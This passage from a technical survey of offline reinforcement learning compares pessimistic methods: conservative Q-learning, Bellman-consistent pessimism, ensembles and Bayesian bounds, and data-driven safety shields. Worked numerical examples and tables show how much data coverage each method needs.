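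Finer guarantees may again require uniform coverage. *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound for nonlinear function classes, and like Yin and Wang's, the bound adapts to the problem. The proof assumes uniform coverage, meaning that any two functions that differ somewhere must also differ noticeably on the data. This assumption generally fails for a log that follows one good policy and little else.

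## Guarantees for conservative Q-learning and other methods without visit counts

A count-based penalty is useful only if the same state appears in the data more than once. Camera images and sensor readings almost never repeat exactly. In a log of a million images, nearly every recorded state-action pair has a count of one, and all other pairs have a count of zero. More data does not help, because new records contain new states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that enough exploration of a finite process eventually visits every pair any desired number of times, but that this is impossible in a continuous process.

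The learner could instead estimate how densely the data fills the region around a pair. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) object that this is hard when states have many dimensions, and that errors in the density estimate add to the loss. Another option is importance sampling, which ignores states and weights each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy was to choose the same actions. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions by coin toss for 20 steps, and the new policy always picks the first. Only about one run in a million (2²⁰) then matches the new policy, and the rest get weight zero.

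Most practical methods estimate Q(s,a) with a neural network, which generalizes from recorded state-action pairs to similar ones. Training brings Q(s,a) close to a target y(s,a), which is the recorded reward plus γ times the network's own estimate for the next state and the action the learned policy would take there. The data may not contain that action. If the network overestimates that action's value, the error spreads to earlier states through the targets.

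### The conservative Q-learning loss

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, lowers these estimates during training. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms to the usual squared error. In each round the method holds the targets fixed and looks for the Q that minimizes

α × ( E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_β[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ E[ (Q(s,a) − y(s,a))² ].

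All three averages are over the states in the dataset. The first uses actions drawn from a distribution μ(a|s) that the designer chooses, usually the current policy. (This μ is not the data distribution μ(s,a) of the earlier sections.) The second uses the recorded actions, so each action a is weighted by π_β(a|s), its share of the records for state s. Minimizing the loss therefore lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. The weight α sets the strength of this effect, and α = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning.

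The main practical version makes μ(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), so the actions with the highest current Q-values get the strongest downward push. Kumar and colleagues implemented this in about 20 extra lines of code, without a separate model of the behaviour policy.

If the learner stores each Q(s,a) as a separate number in a table, the minimum has a simple form. For one state, the part of the loss that contains Q(s,a) is

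α(μ − π_β)Q + ½π_β(Q − y)².

Its derivative is α(μ − π_β) + π_β(Q − y). Setting this to zero and dividing by π_β gives the update

Q(s,a) = y(s,a) − α( μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 ).

Suppose the machine from the earlier examples also has a medium speed, and α is 0.5. The current policy often runs the machine fast, which the foreman seldom did.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the records, π_β | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
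| Probability under the policy, μ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Target y | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Penalty α(μ/π_β − 1) | −0.3 | −0.25 | 2.5 |
| New value | 5.9 | 5.75 | 3.5 |

Fast running goes from having the highest value to the lowest. The other two actions have negative penalties, so their values rise. The average value stays at 5.6 when weighted by the action frequencies in the records, but falls from 5.82 to 4.43 when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

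### A bound for each action or for the state

Without the push-up term, the penalty is αμ/π_β, which is never negative. Kumar and colleagues prove a pointwise lower bound for this version. If μ gives weight only to recorded actions and α is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final estimate is at or below the true Q^π(s,a) for every state in the dataset and every action. The value of α is large enough if the penalty outweighs the sampling error, which is proportional to 1/sqrt(N(s,a)).

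The push-up term destroys the pointwise bound. In the table, slow running ends 0.3 above its target, which is an overestimate if the target is correct. What remains, when μ is the policy π itself, is a bound on the value of the state. The average of the estimates over the policy's actions is at or below V^π(s) for every state in the dataset, again with probability at least 1 − δ and for large enough α. This works because the average penalty is

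α Σ π(π/π_β − 1) = α Σ (π − π_β)²/π_β,

and a sum of squares cannot be negative. In the example it is 0.5 × 2.78 = 1.39, exactly the fall from 5.82 to 4.43. Kumar and colleagues also show that the push-up term must use the recorded actions. With any other distribution, some policy would have a negative average penalty.

The sum is zero if the learned policy matches the behaviour policy. Nothing then offsets the sampling error, and the theorem requires an infinite α. The estimated value of a policy close to the behaviour policy can therefore still be somewhat too high.

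The state-value bound is tighter, but it does not change the policy when the values are stored in a table. The push-up term adds α to every state-action pair in every update. In a process that never ends, this raises all the final values by α/(1 − γ) without changing the ranking of the actions. A network ties the values of different pairs together, so the two versions can differ. On three datasets from a simulated hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues compared the predicted value of the learned policy with its actual return. The full method underestimated the return by 43, 11 and 7, and the version without the push-up term underestimated it by 151, 23 and 157. They also trained 20 networks and took the lowest of the 20 estimates, which was still more than 2,000 too high on each dataset.

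Both bounds hold for a fixed policy. During training the policy changes along with Q, and the corresponding theorem for the softmax version requires the policy to change slowly. Otherwise it may move to actions that the last update did not penalize.

### Unvisited actions fall outside the tabular theorems

The penalty is undefined for an unvisited action because it divides by π_β, which is zero for that action. The pointwise theorem excludes this case by requiring μ to be zero for such actions, and Kumar and colleagues assume for simplicity that every action occurs in every recorded state. The tabular guarantees therefore do not cover the actions for which a learner most needs pessimism.

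The loss still affects unvisited actions. An unvisited action contributes no squared error, only the term αμQ, which has no minimum, so in a table its value would fall forever. Kumar and colleagues mention clamping all values between −2R_max/(1 − γ) and 2R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward. With this clamp, an unvisited action's value drops to the lower limit if μ gives the action any weight. Otherwise, it keeps its initial value.

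The condition is especially restrictive for images. If each state occurs once, the recorded action has a share of 1 and all the others have a share of 0. The theorem then permits only the policy that repeats the recorded action, and that policy's penalty in the full method is zero.

Two further theorems cover functions that generalize between pairs. In the first, Q is linear in a list of features, and the behaviour policy's true probabilities replace the observed shares. The lower bound holds on average over the dataset's states, but not necessarily in each one. Any positive α is enough if a linear function can represent the values exactly; otherwise α must be large enough to offset the approximation error. The second theorem applies to neural networks, but it treats each round as a single small gradient step in which the network behaves like a linear function of its parameters. Neither result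 accounts for sampling error, and Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

### Shares of the data instead of counts

Fast running has a share of 0.1 both in a ten-hour log with one fast hour and in a ten-million-hour log with a million fast hours. The CQL penalty in the table is 2.5 for both logs, whereas a penalty proportional to one over the square root of the count would be 1,000 times smaller for the second. The only way to adjust the CQL penalty to the amount of data is through α, which somebody has to choose.

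The theory allows α to shrink as data accumulates, but the same α applies to every state, and the sufficient value depends on the state with the fewest records. If that state has four records and a typical one has 10,000, α must be 50 times as large as the typical state needs, other things being equal.

A fixed α can reduce CQL's return even with unlimited data. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the tabular case, the policy CQL prefers maximizes the estimated return minus α/(1 − γ) times the sum of squares above, averaged over the states that the policy visits. Take a bandit in which arm A always gives a reward of 0.6 and makes up 90 per cent of the log, while arm B always gives 0.7 and makes up the rest. With one step there is no discounting, so the objective is the expected reward minus α times the sum. At α = 0.1, the policy that maximizes this objective plays B only 14.5 per cent of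 the time and loses about 0.086 per play, however long the log is. It plays B every time only if α is 0.005 or less. This loss occurs even though the data has single-policy coverage, with C* = 10. CQL's pessimism can be harmless if α falls towards zero as data accumulates. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues tuned α automatically for continuous control and kept it constant for Atari games.

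Conservative Q-learning also has a guarantee that compares the learned policy's return with the behaviour policy's. With high probability, the learned policy is worse by at most a sampling error minus the improvement measured in the method's model of the data. This is useful when the behaviour policy is already good, but unlike the theorem for VI-LCB, it does not guarantee a return close to that of the best policy the data covers.

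### Pessimism once, at the starting state

Xie and colleagues dispense with penalties on individual pairs. Their learner starts with a set F of candidate value functions and a set Π of candidate policies. For each policy π, it keeps the functions in F that satisfy the Bellman equation on the data up to a tolerance ε. The Bellman equation requires the value of a pair to equal the expected reward plus γ times the expected next value under π. The learner then evaluates the policy by the remaining function that gives it the lowest value at the starting state s₀, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest:

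π̂ = argmax over π of min f(s₀, π), with f among the functions that fit π.

To test the fit, the learner computes the mean squared difference between f(s,a) and the target r + γf(s′,π). This difference is large even for the correct function if the next state is random. The learner therefore subtracts the smallest mean squared difference that any function in F achieves against the same targets, which removes most of the error due to randomness.

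This discards less than a pointwise penalty because a pointwise bound can combine the lowest values from functions that cannot both be true. Suppose a run begins with a coin toss that gives the operator machine X or machine Y, and two value functions fit the data. One gives X a value of 6 and Y a value of 4, and the other reverses them. The pointwise lower bound is 4 for each machine, so the toss also gets a bound of 4 (ignoring discounting), but it is worth 5 under both functions. If the operator could take a sure 4.5 instead of the toss, the pointwise learner would take it and lose 0.5, while the learner of Xie and colleagues would accept the toss.

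The proof follows the one for bandits with confidence penalties. If every policy's true value function passes the test, the loss relative to any policy π is at most the gap between the highest and lowest values that the functions that pass give π at s₀.

This method also needs a weaker form of coverage than C*. For a policy π, Xie and colleagues take the average squared Bellman error of a function along the path of π, divide it by the same average over the data, and use the largest such ratio over all functions in F. The result is never larger than the largest ratio d^π/μ, with μ again the data distribution. It can be finite even when the policy visits unvisited pairs, as long as every function in F that is wrong there is also noticeably wrong somewhere in the data. If C is this coefficient for the optimal policy, the loss is at most of the order of

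(V_max/(1 − γ)) × sqrt( C × log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where V_max is the largest possible value, n is the number of records, and |F| and |Π| are the sizes of the two sets. The number of states does not appear. When the data covers a policy only in part, the bound has a second term for the uncovered part, which is zero if the remaining functions agree there.

The guarantee assumes that realizability and Bellman completeness hold, at least approximately, for every policy in Π. When values are linear in d features and there are few actions, the method of Xie and colleagues needs about d times fewer samples than the pointwise penalty of Jin and colleagues, which could mean 50 times less data with 50 features.

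The tolerance is harder to set in practice. The theorem sets it to 139 V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n, plus a term for the misfit of F, which the learner needs in advance. With V_max = 10, 10,000 functions, 10,000 policies and δ = 0.05, reducing the tolerance to 1 takes about 300,000 records, even if F fits perfectly. With less data, the learner keeps functions whose typical one-step error is 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

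Searching all policies is also computationally infeasible. The practical version, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), alternates between finding a function with a low value at s₀ and a small Bellman error, and shifting the policy towards actions to which this function assigns high values. PSPI pushes values down only at the start, whereas CQL does so in every recorded state. PSPI's general error bound shrinks more slowly, at a rate of n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. Xie and colleagues left benchmark tests to later work.

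### When the learner can represent only the optimal values

CQL in its Q-learning form targets the optimal value function Q* directly, so its guarantee ideally should not require F to contain the values of every policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that without this requirement, single-policy coverage is not enough, even if F contains Q* and satisfies Bellman completeness.

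In the counterexample, the agent first chooses between two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount Δ. The better one leads to a random state in a large group B, the other to a random state in a large group A. Each group leads to its own final state. In B's final state, the recorded action gives a reward of 1. In A's final state, some action also gives a reward of 1, but the data never contains it, so the agent would have to guess. All four functions in F assign the value 1 to every state in both groups, because an agent that knows the right final action can get a reward of 1 from any of them.

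The learner must find out which first action leads to B. It can either compare the rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or look for a state that appears both after a first action and at the start of a later record, which is rare if the groups are large. If Δ is small enough and the groups are large enough, the required number of samples exceeds any given limit, even though the coverage coefficient is at most 2. This is consistent with the theorem of Xie and colleagues because the four functions do not include the values of policies that choose badly at the end of A.

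Liu and colleagues therefore split the loss into an estimation error and a decision complexity, which measures how hard it is to choose a good policy when several value functions remain plausible. The decision complexity stays small when there is a clear gap between the best and second-best actions, or when the objective rewards staying near a reference policy. For that kind of objective, they reduce the required sample size from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted loss. Bellman completeness can control the estimation error. Their analysis also gives the first sample-size guarantee for CQL outside the tabular setting.

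### Ensembles and posteriors

Another substitute for counts is disagreement. The learner trains several networks, called an ensemble, and treats a wide spread in their estimates as a sign of thin data. *UNIQ* (2026) builds its targets from

r + γ( V̄(s′) − κσ(s′) ),

where V̄ is a value estimate from the ensemble, σ is the disagreement about the next state s′, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. This has the form of a lower confidence bound, but the theorems for such bounds require the penalty to be at least as large as the error. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, as the large overestimates from the 20 networks of Kumar and colleagues show.

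Disagreement between learned models can also overstate the uncertainty that comes from lack of data. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the variance of an ensemble of learned models combines this uncertainty with real randomness in the environment. Only the uncertainty from lack of data shrinks as data accumulates. If a machine breaks in 10 per cent of the hours it runs fast, its breakdowns remain unpredictable even after a million such hours, so a penalty on the total variance would keep discouraging running fast.

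*Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) starts from a posterior, a probability distribution over models and value functions given the data. The lower bound for a state-action pair is its mean value under the posterior minus β times the standard deviation. The policy maximizes this bound minus a penalty for departing from the estimated behaviour policy, and a constraint limits how far it can move in each round. With neural networks, the posterior is only approximate. The theorems are for finite processes and their penalties again use visit counts, so they do not show that the method is calibrated for images or continuous states.

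The proof that the bound lies below the true value also has a gap. It assumes that each round of the calculation shrinks the distance between any two estimates by the factor γ. But part of the penalty is a count-based width b times the largest value in the current estimate, so the factor can be as large as γ(1 + b). At γ = 0.9, this is below 1 only if b is below 0.11. With ten pairs and δ = 0.05, that takes about 970 visits to every pair, including any imaginary visits from the prior. This is close to requiring uniform coverage. Replacing the largest current value with the largest possible one, 1/(1 − γ), would close the gap but increase the penalty.

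Chatterjee also proves a limit on how far the lower bound on the return can fall from one round to the next. The limit grows with the policy's distance from the behaviour policy and with the change permitted per round, both measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With γ = 0.9, values up to 10 and both divergences at 0.02, the limit is 40, four times the highest return any policy could earn.

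## Guarantees for shields computed from data

A shield can use estimated transition probabilities as long as it accounts for the errors in them. Galesloot and colleagues build a robust shield of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. They model the environment as an interval MDP, a decision process that gives each transition probability only as an interval, and judge every action by the worst-case probabilities within those intervals.

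Besides the dataset, the method needs three inputs: the unsafe states, the target states that the agent should reach, and the transition graph, which lists the possible next states after each action without their probabilities. Knowing the graph in advance is a strong assumption, and whether the shield allows an unvisited state-action pair depends on the graph.

### From counts to allowed actions

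The construction has four steps.

1. Count. For each pair (s,a), find the visit count N(s,a) and how often each next state followed.
2. Build intervals. Estimate the probability of every transition in the graph and go one Hoeffding half-width up and down, with the permitted error probability δ divided equally among the transitions. Cut the interval off at 1 and at a tiny positive floor, which is 10⁻⁸ in the experiments. Transitions outside the graph have probability 0.
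3. Find the worst case. For each pair, compute the probability Q(s,a) of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one, if the transition probabilities are as bad as the intervals permit and the agent acts as safely as possible after a.
4. Apply the threshold. Allow a in s if Q(s,a) > 1 − θ.

Q and V stand here for probabilities of success, not for returns. V is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. Everywhere else,

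V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = min over P of Σ P(s′) V(s′),

and P ranges over the probability distributions that fit the intervals. To find the minimum, a program can give every next state its lower limit and then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the next state that has the lowest V.

Suppose the operator must finish an order without breaking the machine, which can be cool or hot. The target state is "finished" and the unsafe state is "broken". Running the machine at slow or fast speed leads to either of these two states. A medium speed, available only when the machine is cool, either finishes the order or makes the machine hot. The graph has ten transitions, so with δ = 0.1 each interval may fail with probability 0.01, and its half-width is sqrt(2.65/N). The risk threshold θ is 0.1.

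| Pair | Records | Breakages | Worst-case risk | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, slow | 1,000 | 20 | 0.071 | Allows |
| Cool, fast | 100 | 5 | 0.213 | Blocks |
| Cool, medium | 0 | none | 0.081 | Allows |
| Hot, slow | 1,000 | 30 | 0.081 | Allows |
| Hot, fast | 0 | none | 1.000 | Blocks |

Fast running broke the cool machine in 5 of 100 records, half the permitted rate, but so few records cannot rule out a risk of 21 per cent. The gap between an action's real risk and the threshold is its slack. If the real risk is 5 per cent, the slack is 0.05, and the shield will block the action until the half-width falls below 0.05, which takes about 1,060 records. A slack of 0.01 would take about 26,500. The agent loses the whole benefit of the action until the shield allows it, and loses nothing after that.

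The medium speed has no records, so both of its intervals run from almost 0 to 1. In the worst case, an unvisited state-action pair almost certainly leads to its worst known successor, so it is as risky as that successor. Of the medium speed's two known successors, the hot state is the worse. A hot machine can still finish the order at slow speed with a worst-case risk of 0.081, so the medium speed has the same worst-case risk and the shield allows it. Running a hot machine fast is also unvisited, but the shield blocks it because the broken state is one of its known successors.

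The floor of 10⁻⁸ matters when an action can leave the state unchanged. Suppose the only known successors of an unvisited state-action pair are the current state and the target. In the worst case, the agent stays put with probability 1 − 10⁻⁸ at every step. It still reaches the target eventually, and the safety rule has no time limit, so the shield treats the action as riskless even though success could take 100 million steps on average. With a floor of zero, the agent might never leave, so the shield would give the same action a success probability of 0.

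Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), an offline method that copies the behaviour policy on state-action pairs with few records and optimizes the rest. Before running SPIBB, they remove the blocked actions from the behaviour policy and divide their probability equally among the allowed ones. On the cool machine, the foreman ran fast in 9.1 per cent of the records. When the shield blocks fast running, half of this share goes to the medium speed, and SPIBB keeps it there because the pair has no records. The learned policy then runs the cool machine 4.5 per cent of the time at a speed that nobody has tried. The risk is within the limit, but the data contains no evidence that the medium speed is worthwhile. Pessimistic value iteration would have given it the value 0 and chosen slow running.

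### Why the allowed actions are safe

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true probabilities. The true model is then among the models over which step 3 takes its minimum, so the worst-case success probability cannot be higher than the true one. For every action a that the shield allows in a state s,

1 − θ < Q(s,a) ≤ the true success probability after a.

The soundness theorem of Galesloot and colleagues uses the same argument as lower confidence bounds in value methods, where a single high-probability event makes the estimates for all state-action pairs too low rather than too high. A value method ranks actions by their bounds, so it can always pick one, but a shield compares each bound with a fixed threshold, so every action may fail in a state with little data.

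The theorem assumes that each state has at least one action above the threshold. In practice, when a state has none, Galesloot and colleagues allow the action with the highest worst-case success probability and any others that come close to it. The guarantee of 1 − θ does not hold in such states.

The way Galesloot and colleagues centre their intervals also weakens the guarantee slightly. Hoeffding's inequality applies to an interval around the observed frequency, but they centre theirs on an estimate that adds a few imaginary observations of each known successor. For example, with four imaginary observations of each of two successors, a successor that never occurs in 100 records gets an estimate of 3.7 per cent instead of zero. The intervals would have to be a little wider to keep the stated confidence.

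As with other threshold shields, the guarantee covers single actions, not the total risk of a policy. It also does not limit how much the shield can reduce return. Galesloot and colleagues prove only that shielded SPIBB finds the best policy in the estimated model among those that take only actions the shield allows and copy the adjusted behaviour policy on rarely recorded state-action pairs.

### When the transition graph is unknown

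*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) considers both known and unknown graphs. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution and are much narrower than Hoeffding's for rare events. If an action never broke the machine in 1,000 records, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its risk is 0.5 per cent at the 99 per cent confidence level, compared with 5.1 per cent from Hoeffding's inequality.

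But no number of records can bring this limit down to zero, because without a graph the worst case gives some probability to unsafe states that never followed the action in the data. An extra risk of 0.5 per cent may be acceptable for an order that takes one hour. But if the machine has to run indefinitely, the same risk every hour makes a breakdown certain eventually, so no action meets any risk limit below 1.

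A common remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least a minimum probability p_min. If the lower confidence limits on the observed successors' probabilities add up to more than 1 − p_min, the method can rule out any other successor. With p_min = 0.01 and an error probability of 0.01, this takes 528 records of an action that always led to the same state. With p_min = 0.001, it takes about 5,300.

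Setting p_min too high can hide real dangers. Suppose the true breakage risk is 0.5 per cent and the designer has set p_min to 1 per cent. There is a 7 per cent chance that 528 records contain no breakage, in which case the method treats the action as riskless. More records would eventually include a breakage, but the stated confidence level holds only if p_min is no larger than the smallest nonzero true probability.

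A minimum transition probability does not help with a state-action pair that never appears in the data. No successor state has a positive lower limit on its probability, so the action might lead to an unsafe state with probability 1. The action's worst-case success probability is therefore 0, and a threshold shield blocks it unless the state has no acceptable action.

### A risk budget for the whole run

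Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the total probability p that a run ever breaks the safety rule. Their shield keeps a violation budget, which is the violation probability still permitted for the rest of the run. The budget starts at p. At each step, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions and also assigns a new budget to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

- The budget of a next state must be at least β, an upper bound on the worst-case violation probability from there if the agent acts as safely as possible. In an unsafe state, β is 1.
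- The average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

In the four-step example of Könighofer and colleagues, let p be 0.2. The risky action has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, so if the agent takes it and survives, the remaining budget v must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.2, which means v is at most 0.111. After surviving a second risky action, the agent has 0.012 left, enough to take a third with probability 12 per cent. The total risk is then exactly 20 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under a threshold shield.

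The shield is sound because the expected budget never rises and a run that has broken the rule has a budget of 1, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the starting budget p. This bound holds for every model within the intervals, and therefore for the true environment whenever the intervals contain it. The bound covers the whole run, unlike the theorem of Galesloot and colleagues.

With a budget, the shield can also limit how often the agent takes an action that the data don't record in the current state, instead of forbidding it. Such an action has a worst-case risk of 1. If the budget is 0.1 and the safest recorded action has a worst-case risk of 0.05, the agent may take the unrecorded action about 5 per cent of the time.

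Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield is optimal for the learned model. If β is exact and the shield sees the full state, for every policy that stays within the limit p under all probabilities in the intervals, the shield allows a policy with the same return. If β is only an upper bound, the agent may lose some return. With an error of 0.001 in β and a gap of 0.05 between p and the value of β at the start, the loss is at most 2 per cent of the largest possible difference in return.

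This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive, because their theorem covers shields that base their decisions only on what the agent has done so far. With a budget, the agent in their coin-toss counterexample must tell the shield before the toss how it will divide the risk between the fatal actions on the two sides, for instance 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and the shield can then enforce this plan.

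### How close the shield comes to the best safe policy

Optimality for the learned model does not rule out a large loss, because a policy may be safe in the true environment but not under every model within the intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound this loss as well. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the best policy under the shield earns at most 2Bε less than the best policy that is truly safe, where

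ε = ε_β + ηH/(κ + ηH).

Here ε_β is the numerical error from β, which is zero if β is exact. H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until a run either breaks the rule or can no longer break it. With a safety margin of κ, some policy keeps the worst-case violation probability at or below p − κ. η is the largest total variation distance, over all pairs, between the true distribution of next states and any distribution within the intervals. Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

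The fraction comes from mixing two policies. Take a policy that is safe in the true environment. Under another model within the intervals, its run departs from the true course with probability at most η at each step, so its violation probability is at most p + ηH. Now suppose that, before the run starts, the agent switches with probability r to the extra-safe policy. The worst-case violation probability becomes at most

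(1 − r)(p + ηH) + r(p − κ),

which equals p if r = ηH/(κ + ηH). The mixture is safe under every model, and it differs from the original policy only with probability r.

One unvisited pair can make this bound almost useless. If the graph is unknown, the intervals allow that pair's action to lead to a state it never reaches in reality, so η = 1. With H = 10 and κ = 0.05, the fraction is 10/10.05, or 0.995. The bound then allows a loss of 1.99B, although no two policies can differ by more than 2B. Perfect data on all the other pairs would not help, because η is the maximum over all pairs.

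This version of the theorem does not apply to such a case, because it requires all models within the intervals to have the same graph. A known graph and a positive lower bound on every transition probability would satisfy this requirement, but η stays close to 1 if one of the known successors is rare. If that successor's true probability is 0.001, η is about 0.999, and the fraction is still 0.995. H = 10 is also optimistic, because a tiny lower bound allows models in which a run takes millions of steps to settle.

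A second version, for discounted rewards, places no condition on the graph. It compares the models only over the first T steps and adds γ^T to account for all later steps. With η = 1, κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the bound is at least 99.95 per cent of the largest possible loss for every choice of T.

The bound is weak even when every pair has been visited. With the same H and κ, η must be below 0.0006 for the fraction to fall to 0.1. An action with two equally likely outcomes would need more than five million records to meet this limit at the 99 per cent level, and every other uncertain pair would also have to meet it.

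The actual loss may be much smaller than the guarantee allows. If no good policy uses the unvisited pair, blocking it may not reduce the return at all. The proof compares the models only along the path of the policy in question, so the same argument seems to work with η taken over just the pairs that this policy visits. The data would then have to cover two policies, the one that earns the return and the extra-safe one that provides the margin κ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not state this version, and their published theorem in effect requires uniform coverage.

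### Losses that remain with unlimited data

With unlimited data, the intervals shrink to points and the loss from limited data disappears. The robust shield of Galesloot and colleagues then becomes an ordinary threshold shield, which causes a separate loss because it ignores the risk that the agent has already taken. In the four-step example, an agent with a total limit of 10 per cent could safely take the risky action once. A threshold shield allows the action every time if θ is above 0.1 and never if θ is lower, so no value of θ permits exactly one use, even if the designer knows the probabilities exactly.

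Keeping track of history removes some of this loss, but a shield without declared budgets still needs an assumption about how the agent would behave on paths it did not take. Heck and colleagues study two extreme assumptions for the case where the model is fully known. Their pessimistic shield assumes the agent takes the greatest possible risk on all other paths, and their optimistic shield assumes it takes the least.

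In one example, the agent can take a 10 per cent risk or no risk in each of two states, and then faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk in a third. The total risk must not exceed 20 per cent. The agent proposes to toss a fair coin in the first state to decide whether to take the risk. The total is 14.5 per cent if the agent then avoids the second risk, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss. The total is about 23 per cent if the agent always takes the second risk, so the pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss. The pessimistic shield is always safe but blocks some safe policies, while the optimistic shield allows all safe policies and some unsafe ones.

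Heck and colleagues also define saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the example with the fatal actions, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right. An agent that needs the fatal action on the other side loses return, even though its policy is safe. To approach a saturated shield, they start by allowing only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's past choices and allow each one that keeps the total risk within the limit. The order matters because allowing a useless choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a later one.

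In a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20 per cent, a shield that used history left 66 per cent of a reward-seeking agent's choices unchanged. A version that ignored history left 24 per cent unchanged, and a shield that allowed only the safest actions left 21 per cent. In a power-management task with the same limit and an agent that acted at random, the version without history interfered less, leaving practically all choices unchanged, compared with 84 per cent for the version with history. A shield that ignores history can apply the data from one logged choice to every visit to the same state.

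Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, control the risk of the whole run without memory. They look for the largest set of allowed state-action pairs such that every deterministic policy within it meets the safety requirement, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. In the four-step example with a 10 per cent limit, the result would allow the risky action only at one step, chosen by the optimizer rather than the agent, and block it at the other three.

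Their example in the same framework shows how too little data can rule out actions that more data would allow. A robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. A fast action succeeds with an estimated probability of 0.78, while a medium action is less risky but must work twice. If the intervals extend 0.1 either way, only the fast action is allowed, and if they extend 0.05, both are. Wide intervals affect the medium action more because its uncertainty enters twice. For instance, if each use had an estimated success probability of 0.9, the wider interval would give a worst case of 0.8² = 0.64, just below the required 0.65.

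Huynh and colleagues give every pair the same weight by default, so the optimizer gives a higher score to keeping two useless actions than to keeping one valuable one. A designer can change the weights, but would need to know which actions are valuable before the agent has learned this.

### Shields learned as automata

The methods described so far assume that the designer knows the relevant states. Automata learning instead infers a finite model from recorded sequences of actions and observations. It first arranges the sequences in a tree, then merges nodes whose recorded continuations are similar. If an action was never recorded in a merged state, the model has no transition for it, and the designer must decide how to handle it.

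Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, use opposite rules for unseen actions during and after training. While the agent is still exploring, they assume that an unseen action leaves the state unchanged, and the shield allows it. For the final shield, they propose assuming that such an action leads straight to a violation, which normally blocks it. They reject this rule for training because it would prevent exploration.

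The training rule is optimistic about unseen actions. The shield blocks an action if its probability of staying safe over the next two steps is less than 95 per cent of the best available probability. In the model, an unseen action that leaves a safe state unchanged is safe with probability 1, so it sets the best available probability. If every known action in a state carries a 10 per cent risk over those two steps, the shield blocks all of them and leaves only the unseen ones.

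In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) always allow actions whose transitions are missing from the learned model. They send every missing transition to an extra state that is safe forever, on the grounds that there is no evidence against the action. Brorholt and colleagues also define an optimistic alternative to their robust shield for interval MDPs.

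Even so, the shield of Waga and colleagues can block an action in a situation where the agent has never tried it. If the algorithm merges two situations and the action caused a crash in one, the shield blocks it in both. This can prevent accidents. But early in training, when there are few records, the algorithm may merge situations that are different and block harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two situations only if the records show the same sufficiently long sequence of events following both.

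Their safety theorem holds only if the learned model contains every sequence of events that can occur in the real system and predicts the right outputs for each one. If the model is missing transitions, the theorem gives no protection when the agent tries something new. A robust shield has a guarantee at every sample size if its assumptions about the graph or the minimum probability are correct, but it may block nearly every action when data is scarce.

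## The coverage each kind of pessimism needs, compared on one dataset

The example is a decision with one state, one step and three actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5 and never fails, and the log contains 1,000 tries of it. Action B gives a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. The log contains 100 tries of B with five failures, which matches its true failure rate of 5 per cent. The log contains no tries of action C. Failure is the unsafe outcome, and the risk threshold θ is 0.1. With δ = 0.05 for each estimate, the Hoeffding half-width is 0.043 for A and 0.136 for B.

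| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.95 | unknown |
| LCB score | 0.457 | 0.814 | 0 (the floor) |
| Observed failure rate | 0 | 0.05 | unknown |
| Upper bound on the risk | 0.043 | 0.186 | 1 |
| Shield | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |

The LCB rule takes B, whose true mean is 0.95, so the rule's pessimism loses no reward compared with A. The shield blocks B because the data are compatible with a risk of up to 18.6 per cent. The agent is left with A, which has a mean reward 0.45 lower than B's.

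B's reward is 1 minus its failures, so the uncertainty about B is the same for both methods. Their results differ because they compare their bounds with different numbers. LCB compares B's score with A's, and the true gap of 0.45 is much larger than the penalty. Even with one failure in 20 tries, B would score 0.646, enough to beat A. The shield compares the upper bound on B's risk with 0.1, and B's true risk is only 0.05 below that.

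### How many tries the shield needs

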